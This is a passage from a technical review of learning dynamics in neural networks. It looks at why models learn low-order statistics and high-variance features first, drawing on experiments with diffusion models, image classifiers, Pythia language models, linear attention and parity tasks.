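The clone tests don't show whether a network learns the covariance first because of its order or its strength. Wang and Pehlevan's work on diffusion models helps answer this because it compares strong and weak features within the covariance.

The training of a linear denoiser has an exact solution. Along a principal component with variance λ, the weights approach their final value at a rate proportional to λ + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. High-variance components therefore converge first, especially at low noise. In the images the denoiser generates, the variance along each component comes close to its target after a training time of about 1/λ, so a component with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as long. In photographs of faces, high-variance components describe the broad shape of the face and low-variance components describe fine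 texture, so stopping training early would leave mistakes in the details.

They then trained nonlinear networks and measured when the variance of the generated images approached its target along each component. For a fully connected network and Gaussian data, the time still scaled as roughly 1/λ, with measured exponents between 1.05 and 1.13. For 32 × 32 photographs of faces, the exponents were only 0.48 for components whose variance had to grow and 0.35 for those whose variance had to shrink. With these exponents, a component with a tenth of the variance takes about three times as long if its variance has to grow and about twice as long if it has to shrink. The networks also learned higher-variance components first on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of animal faces.

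In a convolutional U-Net, the order almost disappeared. All components that had to grow did so at about the same time, and the early samples showed coherent local patches instead of blurred faces. Wang and Pehlevan think that small filters tie many waves together, so the network learns them as a group. Narrow networks with 4 channels per layer learned more slowly and in a clearer order than networks with 128.

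Together with the clone experiment, this is evidence that signal strength does not fully explain the order of learning. A convolutional U-Net learned strong and weak parts of the covariance almost together, yet a network of the same type learned the covariance before the higher-order statistics. But the two experiments used different images and settings, and the higher-order signal may be much weaker than even the weak parts of the covariance. A better test would measure when a single network learns the strong parts of the covariance, the weak parts, and the higher-order statistics.

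*Position* (2026), an essay on why AI research should study training dynamics, suggests instead that networks may be biased toward frequent patterns, which may happen to be of low order in nature or in the data people collect. Clone experiments can't rule this out, because they preserve the statistics of real images. The solvable models can, but only for their synthetic data.

### Too few samples for an isolated cumulant

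When the U-Net's losses parted, it had processed about 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 images. We can compare this with the theory for a single cumulant spike, where d is the number of pixels:

| | CIFAR-10, d = 1,024 | CelebA, d = 6,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the training set | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| d log² d | 49,000 | 490,000 |
| d² | 1.0 million | 41 million |
| d³ | 1.1 billion | 260 billion |

Projected SGD would need about d³ samples, or 10,000 times as many as the U-Net used on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the loss could reduce this to d², still ten times as many as the U-Net used. For CelebA, d² is 400 times the size of the whole training set. The network saw the same faces repeatedly with fresh noise, but this repetition didn't add new faces.

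Bardone and colleagues do not expect an exact match, because the theory leaves out constant factors and describes one neuron, while the experiment trained a deep network with Adam. But they also conclude that even d² samples would not explain how early the curves diverge, and they attribute this gap to the cumulant spike being isolated in the model.

If the latent variables are correlated, slightly more than d log² d samples are enough to find the cumulant spike, which could close the gap. For CIFAR-10, this is about half the number of samples the U-Net used. The constants are unknown, so such close agreement is partly luck, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

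Bardone and Goldt's loss curves also suggest that the latent variables in real images are not independent. In their synthetic task, the loss had long plateaus when the latent variables were independent and fell smoothly when they were correlated. On CIFAR-10, the loss also fell smoothly. Correlation is a good candidate explanation, but many small steps at different times would also add up to a smooth curve. Nobody has measured the relevant correlations in real images and shown that they cause the faster learning.

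Ricci and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the variances of the waves. They proved that a single neuron needs about N³ samples to learn from phases if all N directions have the same variance. If the variances instead follow a power law, as in photographs, the number of samples can fall to little more than N. This holds even if the variances are the same in both classes and so don't help to tell them apart. In experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, convolutional networks also learned phases faster when the variances followed a power law.

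A rough calculation suggests why. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) describe Ruderman and Bialek's photographs of trees, rocks and a stream, in which the power of the waves fell roughly as the inverse square of their frequency. In two dimensions, the number of waves up to a given frequency grows as the square of that frequency, so the variance of the i-th strongest wave is roughly proportional to 1/i. Among 1,024 waves, the strongest then accounts for about 13 per cent of the total variance. The output w·x of a random neuron has a typical correlation of 0.37 with this wave, compared with 0.03 if all waves were equally strong.

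A random start therefore has a noticeable correlation with the strong waves. For the hundredth wave, the correlation is only about 0.04, so most of the advantage is gone. By this estimate, a power law helps a network find higher-order structure much more in coarse features than in fine ones.

Small filters could account for part of the gap too. If the non-Gaussian structure lies within patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the relevant dimension is 64 instead of 1,024, and d³ is only about 262,000 patches. One CIFAR-10 image contains 625 overlapping patches, so about 420 images would be enough if the patches were independent. The true number would be higher because they are far from independent, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on treating every pixel as a separate dimension. Small filters can't be the full explanation, because the fully connected network of Bardone and Goldt also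 picked up non-Gaussian structure quickly.

We could test the role of correlated latent variables more directly by changing the dependence between coarse patterns and edge-like filters while keeping the distribution along each one fixed. If correlation is the cause, weakening it should make the losses on real and clone data diverge later. Repeating the experiment with flattened variances would test the power-law explanation.

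### When the next step never comes

A network may also stop before it learns the harder feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a vehicle from CIFAR-10. One class had a 0 above a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class almost perfectly. GoogLeNet, one of the networks they tested, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

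Four convolutional networks trained on 50,000 of these pairs were then tested on images with one half replaced by a random half from either class. Randomizing the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while randomizing the vehicles left accuracy unchanged and the networks' confidence scores essentially the same. Combining several networks didn't reduce this reliance on the digits, and neither did adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading changes to the training images.

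Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. In their data, a single cut along one coordinate separates the two classes. Along a second coordinate, one class lies between two clusters of the other, so separating them takes two cuts. After training, the weights on the easy coordinate are about √d times as large as those on the harder one, up to logarithmic factors, and the weights on the harder one have barely moved from their random starting values.

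The likely reason is that once the network can use the digits to classify images correctly with high confidence, the loss is nearly zero, and so is the gradient that could lead it to learn about vehicles. In contrast, a denoiser that has learned the covariance can still reduce its loss by learning higher-order structure if the images are non-Gaussian. A classifier that has found a shortcut therefore may not follow the same sequence of steps as a denoiser.

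A shortcut can block harder features even when it is imperfect. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the easy feature allowed only 95 per cent accuracy, while several harder features each allowed 100 per cent. Fully connected networks used only the easy one and reached about 95 per cent on new data. They reached 98 to 99.9 per cent on the training data, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions, which again left little error to drive the learning of a better rule. When the easy feature was removed, the same networks learned the harder ones perfectly from the same number of samples.

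Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reused the pairs of digits and vehicles with a four-layer fully connected network. After ordinary training, swapping the digits between the classes again raised the error to nearly 100 per cent, and swapping the vehicles again had no effect. Training with Muon didn't make the network use the vehicles either, although Muon had spread learning over more features in the experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues.

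Yunis then trained the network in rounds. After each round, he recorded the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix, reset the weights and trained again with those directions blocked. In the first round, the strongest directions detected digits. In later rounds, the network relied on finer and finer details of the digits, and eventually on the vehicles. By then, swapping the vehicles produced errors above 70 per cent. The error on ordinary test images also rose, because vehicles are harder to classify than digits.

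Yunis also checked whether the networks held information about vehicles that their answers didn't reveal. A linear classifier applied to the networks' middle layers told cars from trucks with 65 per cent accuracy for five networks from early rounds and 69 per cent for five from late rounds, where guessing would give 50 per cent. He cautions that both figures are probably too high, because this classifier has nearly as much capacity as the original network.

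The two studies are largely compatible. Yunis, like Shah and colleagues, found that vehicles don't affect the output after ordinary training. A middle layer can still contain information about the vehicles, since it can pass on details of the image that the final layers don't use. Yunis also showed that the network can learn the harder feature from the same data if training blocks the easier one. But blocking directions helped little in larger image classifiers, where combining networks from successive rounds gave 30.4 per cent accuracy on a related task, compared with 29.8 per cent for networks trained independently. The blocked networks had probably found the same features again in different directions.

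## Tests on language models

Words aren't numbers, so we can't directly compute the covariance of a text. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest statistics of a text are the frequencies of its n-grams, which are single tokens (unigrams), adjacent pairs (bigrams), triples (trigrams) and longer sequences. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that these frequencies are the moments of a text, just as averages of pixels and of products of pixels are the moments of an image.

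The proof replaces each token by a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token it is. If the vocabulary is "apple" and "pear", the text "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Over many texts, the average of the first number is the probability that a text starts with "apple". The average product of the first and last numbers is the probability that it starts with "apple" and ends with "pear". The average product of k numbers from different positions, called a moment of order k, is the probability of k particular tokens at those positions. A language model turns these lists into its internal vectors by a linear map, which preserves the order of the moments.

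The theorem covers pairs of tokens at any distance, but most experiments count only adjacent pairs. Text with the right bigram frequencies can still have the wrong covariance between distant tokens.

Bigram probabilities also depend on how common each token is. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, they split into two parts:

log p(b | a) = log p(b) + log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

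The last term is zero when the tokens are independent, so it resembles a cumulant. A model that has learned only unigram frequencies already gets the first term right, and its predictions can correlate with bigram probabilities before it learns anything about pairs.

### Editing images and generating text

Belrose and colleagues used two tests. The first, the clone test from the image experiments, removes the higher-order statistics. The second changes the low-order statistics of a real image and leaves the rest as intact as possible. If a network relies on the mean and covariance, it should classify an airplane image as a truck when the image is altered to have the mean and covariance of truck images.

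To move images from a class with mean μ and covariance Σ to a class with mean μ′ and covariance Σ′, they applied

T(x) = A(x − μ) + μ′,

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2).

For a single pixel, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. For whole images, this map moves Gaussian data the smallest average squared distance. A simpler edit changed each pixel's distribution separately.

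Two modern image classifiers, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, were trained for 65,536 steps with 128 images per step. On CIFAR-10, when an image's pixel distribution was edited to match a target class, the networks tended to assign the image to that class between about steps 16 and 4,096, most often at step 512. When the edit also changed the covariance, ConvNeXt chose the target class for over 40 per cent of images after 1,024 steps, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

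The clone test gave the same order. Accuracy on images with independently drawn pixels peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on Gaussian images with matching covariance. By the end of training, both accuracies had often fallen below chance. Handwritten digits were an exception, probably because their mean and covariance are enough to produce recognisable digits.

Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. They generated unigram text by drawing each token independently, and bigram text by drawing each token based on the one before it. They also generated 3-gram and 4-gram text.

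The loss on unigram and bigram text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigram text and then for bigram text. It rose until about step 1,024, as we would expect once a model relies on structure that the generated text lacks. Unlike in the image experiments, the loss then fell again.

The second fall is probably due to in-context learning, which here means using the earlier part of a sequence to predict the rest better. In the largest Pythia model, the loss was at first the same at every position in a sequence. At later checkpoints, it was lower towards the end of a sequence, as if the model was using the earlier text to identify what kind of sequence it was. This began by step 1,000 for unigram text and after step 8,000 for bigram text. A falling loss on a text clone therefore doesn't always mean that the model is learning the statistics of its training data.

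The loss on 3-gram and 4-gram text never rose, although the 3-gram loss levelled off for a while. Different random seeds gave nearly the same curves.

### Limiting how many tokens interact

N-gram text limits both how many tokens can interact and how far apart they can be. A trigram generator, for example, can't connect words ten places apart. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on distance by using cloned datasets that restrict only how many tokens can interact at once.

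To build a clone, they trained a special transformer to fill in masked tokens. Its attention weights depend only on the positions of the tokens, not on their content. With one layer, the score of a candidate for the gap is a sum of contributions from single tokens, so the model captures only pairs. A second layer, with squaring in between, adds products of two tokens, which together with the masked token makes an interaction of order three. Each further layer doubles the size of the products, so n layers reach order

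2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1.

An appendix gives n + 1 instead, which doesn't fit this doubling. Rende and colleagues generated text from such a model by taking 620 real sequences and making 20 passes over them, proposing a replacement for one token at a time. The third-order clone contains passages such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer of the BERT type, which also fills in masked tokens, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used SGD and tested the model on each clone:

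| Model that generated the clone | Highest order | Loss of the BERT model on the clone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 special layers | 3 | little change after 10,000 steps |
| 4 special layers | 9 | little change after 30,000 steps |
| 6 special layers | 33 | still falling at 100,000 steps |
| ordinary BERT | no set limit | still falling at 100,000 steps |

The losses on all clones started to fall at about step 5,000 but did not diverge until about step 6,000. On Wikipedia text, the loss on the low-order clones stopped falling after about 60 passes through the data, while the loss on a high-order clone continued to fall. A two-layer GPT-Neo, which predicts the next token, stopped improving on low-order clones within 500 steps. Its loss curve showed a single drop, so the order of learning was again not visible in the loss itself.

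The clones differ in more than their order. The deeper generators also fitted the stories better overall, so part of the difference may come from how realistic the text is. Rende and colleagues also acknowledge that, because sampling started from real sentences, some of the structure of those sentences may have survived.

A synthetic test trained the special three-layer transformer on sequences of 20 symbols, with the order of interactions set to four. The loss plateaued at the lowest value possible using interactions between pairs of symbols, then at the lowest value possible using triples, before the model reached the full solution. The layers changed in order from last to first.

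The architecture contributes to this order. In the two-layer version, the pair term contains one attention weight and the triple term contains a product of three. If all weights start at 0.01, the pair term starts at 0.01 and the triple term at 0.000001. Rende and colleagues showed that, in a simplified model, the last layer can learn the covariance while the first layer stays at zero. Third-order correlations in the data can then make this state unstable, so the first layer begins to grow.

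### Grammar rules, from phrases to sentences

Text also has nested structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) represented this with a random grammar in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*. A symbol at the top of a tree expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and so on for L levels. The bottom row is the visible text. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely expansions, called synonyms.

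A diffusion model can learn the lowest rules by memorising the vm valid groups of neighbouring tokens, which takes about vm samples. Synonyms appear in the same contexts, so the model can group them by their correlations with other tokens. To learn higher rules, it treats each group as a single symbol and repeats the process one level up.

For a rule at level ℓ ≥ 2, the relevant correlation has a size of about (v³mˡ⁺²)^(−1/2), where the raised l stands for ℓ. With P samples, the sampling noise is about (v²mP)^(−1/2). The correlation becomes visible when the two are equal, which gives

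P ≈ v mˡ⁺¹.

With 20 symbols, 10 synonyms, two branches and four levels, the model needs about 200 samples for the first level, 20,000 for the second, 200,000 for the third and 2 million for the fourth. Even 2 million is a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10¹⁶ sentences the grammar can produce.

The formula assumes that a network learns a rule as soon as the correlation is detectable. Favero and colleagues trained convolutional diffusion models on datasets of different sizes and checked 1,024 sequences generated by each model. The models learned the levels in order and at sample sizes that scaled as predicted. Models trained on fresh samples learned the levels in the same order.

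The calculation suggests that higher rules take longer to learn because their signals are weaker, even though the sequence looks like a progression from low-order to high-order statistics. Once the model has grouped the synonyms at one level, the next signal is again a correlation between one token and a group of s symbols. The number of symbols involved stays the same, but each extra level weakens the correlation by a factor of √m.

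Favero and colleagues also trained a text diffusion model with 165 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens from web pages. Until the model had trained on about 70 million tokens, its output had no measurable correlations between tokens. After a billion tokens, neighbouring words fitted together but sentences didn't make sense, and after 10 billion the text stayed coherent over longer stretches.

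In a model trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, textures appeared first, then object-like parts and finally whole scenes. Comparisons using the layers of a trained image classifier showed that the generated images matched real ones first in local features and later in global ones. Both experiments show coherence spreading over longer distances, but this doesn't necessarily mean that more tokens or pixels interact at once.

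### Attention heads that learn one at a time

A transformer's attention layer contains several heads, each of which collects information from other tokens. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found a staircase in a version of attention simple enough to analyse. Each input contains N example pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The vector w changes from one input to the next, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

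Linear attention omits the softmax step of ordinary attention. If β is the average of yx over the examples, a head with a value weight a, a key vector k and a query vector q contributes

a (β·k)(q·x)

to the prediction. Suppose k and q point along a principal component of the inputs with variance λ, and all three weights have size u. While u is small, it grows at a rate of λ²u², so a component with four times the variance starts growing 16 times as fast. One head learns the strongest component, another head learns the next, and so on.

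In an experiment with four dimensions of variance 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 31 examples per input, the loss fell in four steps. We can calculate from the solution at each plateau that the loss fell from 1 to about 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and then 0.14.

Many theoretical papers merge the key and query weights into one matrix. With enough heads, both versions can represent the same predictions, but the merged version has only one abrupt drop in loss because it is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one output, which has a single mode to learn. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference in attention with softmax. The data and the task were identical, so whether a staircase appeared depended on how the weights multiply each other. The optimiser matters too, since the spectral gradient descent of Dragutinović and colleagues trains all heads at once.

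### Parity: when fresh data slow training down

In the parity task, a network receives a string of d bits and must output whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. With the bits written as ±1, this is a single product of coordinates, the hard target without a staircase described earlier. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small GPT-style transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain fully connected networks, on parities where the hidden subset contained half of the bits.

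With 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also reached 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more. With fresh examples at every step, it failed beyond 10 bits. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit strings, in per cent. In the last two columns, the number of steps grows with the dataset, so training uses each example about 320 times.

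| Examples | Training, 10,000 steps | Test, 10,000 steps | Training, scaled steps | Test, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |

With the smallest dataset, the transformer memorised the examples. With the largest, it hadn't fitted the training data after 10,000 steps, but it learned the task perfectly when trained for longer. So more data slowed training without lowering the accuracy the transformer could eventually reach. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the dataset's size didn't completely remove the slowdown. On 22-bit strings, training accuracy was 90.4 per cent with 24,000 examples and 77.1 per cent with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps.

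The theory of online SGD doesn't cover repeated samples, and the label transformations described earlier don't help with two-valued labels. One possibility is that small datasets contain chance correlations that repeated training can exploit but that average out over fresh samples. Among 8,000 examples, a single bit typically has a chance correlation of about 0.01 with the answer. Paren suggests, without testing it, that more varied data make the gradient noisier.

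Paren also flipped some of the labels at random. Transformers performed better than MLPs with this noise but worse on longer strings. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. All runs used Adam or its variant AdamW, and the hidden subset grew with d, so the experiment doesn't test the powers of d predicted for SGD.

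### One curve, several explanations

Models other than Pythia also learn short n-grams before long ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports the same phases in transformers and in small Mamba and RWKV models, which don't use standard attention. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models each represent unigram frequencies along one internal direction. In Pythia, this direction appears within a few thousand training steps, but the study doesn't show when the other three families learned unigram frequencies.

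Frequency alone could produce this order. A pair of tokens can't occur more often than either of its tokens. Suppose a token occurs once in every 1,000 tokens, and a particular second token follows it one time in 100. In a million tokens, the first token appears about 1,000 times and the pair about 10 times, so typical counting errors are 3 per cent for the token and 32 per cent for the pair. A program that only counted n-grams, with no preference for shorter ones, would therefore also estimate unigram frequencies accurately first.

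Several newer results fit both explanations. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn tokens earlier if a short context is enough to predict them, but token frequency also affects the timing. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), n-gram statistics of the training text predicted when Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters would learn individual facts. For the two smaller models, unigrams mattered most early on and longer groups later. At the end, trigrams had 2.7 to 4.9 times the weight of unigrams in the fitted formula. This prediction doesn't separate the effect of order from that of frequency. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the plateau before models learn facts also depends on how often the people and things involved appear in the data.

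A third explanation is that predicting from higher-order n-grams requires more parts of the model to work together. A transformer can predict from unigram frequencies without using its input, and from bigrams using only the current token. For trigrams, it needs attention to retrieve the previous token. In-context learning often uses induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

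*Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified attention model with small initial weights. In the first stage of training, the weights outside the attention block grow along a single direction, while the key and query weights stay near their starting size. The similar phases in Mamba and RWKV suggest that attention isn't the whole cause, but those models must also carry information forward from earlier tokens.

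The synthetic tasks show that more than one of these causes is real. In the parity task, longer parities are harder even though all bits are equally frequent. In linear attention, the model learns components by variance, although they all have the same order. Merging two sets of weights removes the steps. These results don't show how much each cause contributes in ordinary text.

Intervening during training would help. *Position* cites an experiment that changed the point in training at which a language model developed internal syntactic structure, and confirmed that this structure led to a later jump in grammatical ability. To separate the effect of order from that of frequency, one could make selected trigrams more common while keeping the frequencies of their tokens and pairs fixed, then measure whether the model learns them sooner. Such experiments are expensive but possible for fairly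 large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a project that trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data to find out what knowledge the filtering removed.
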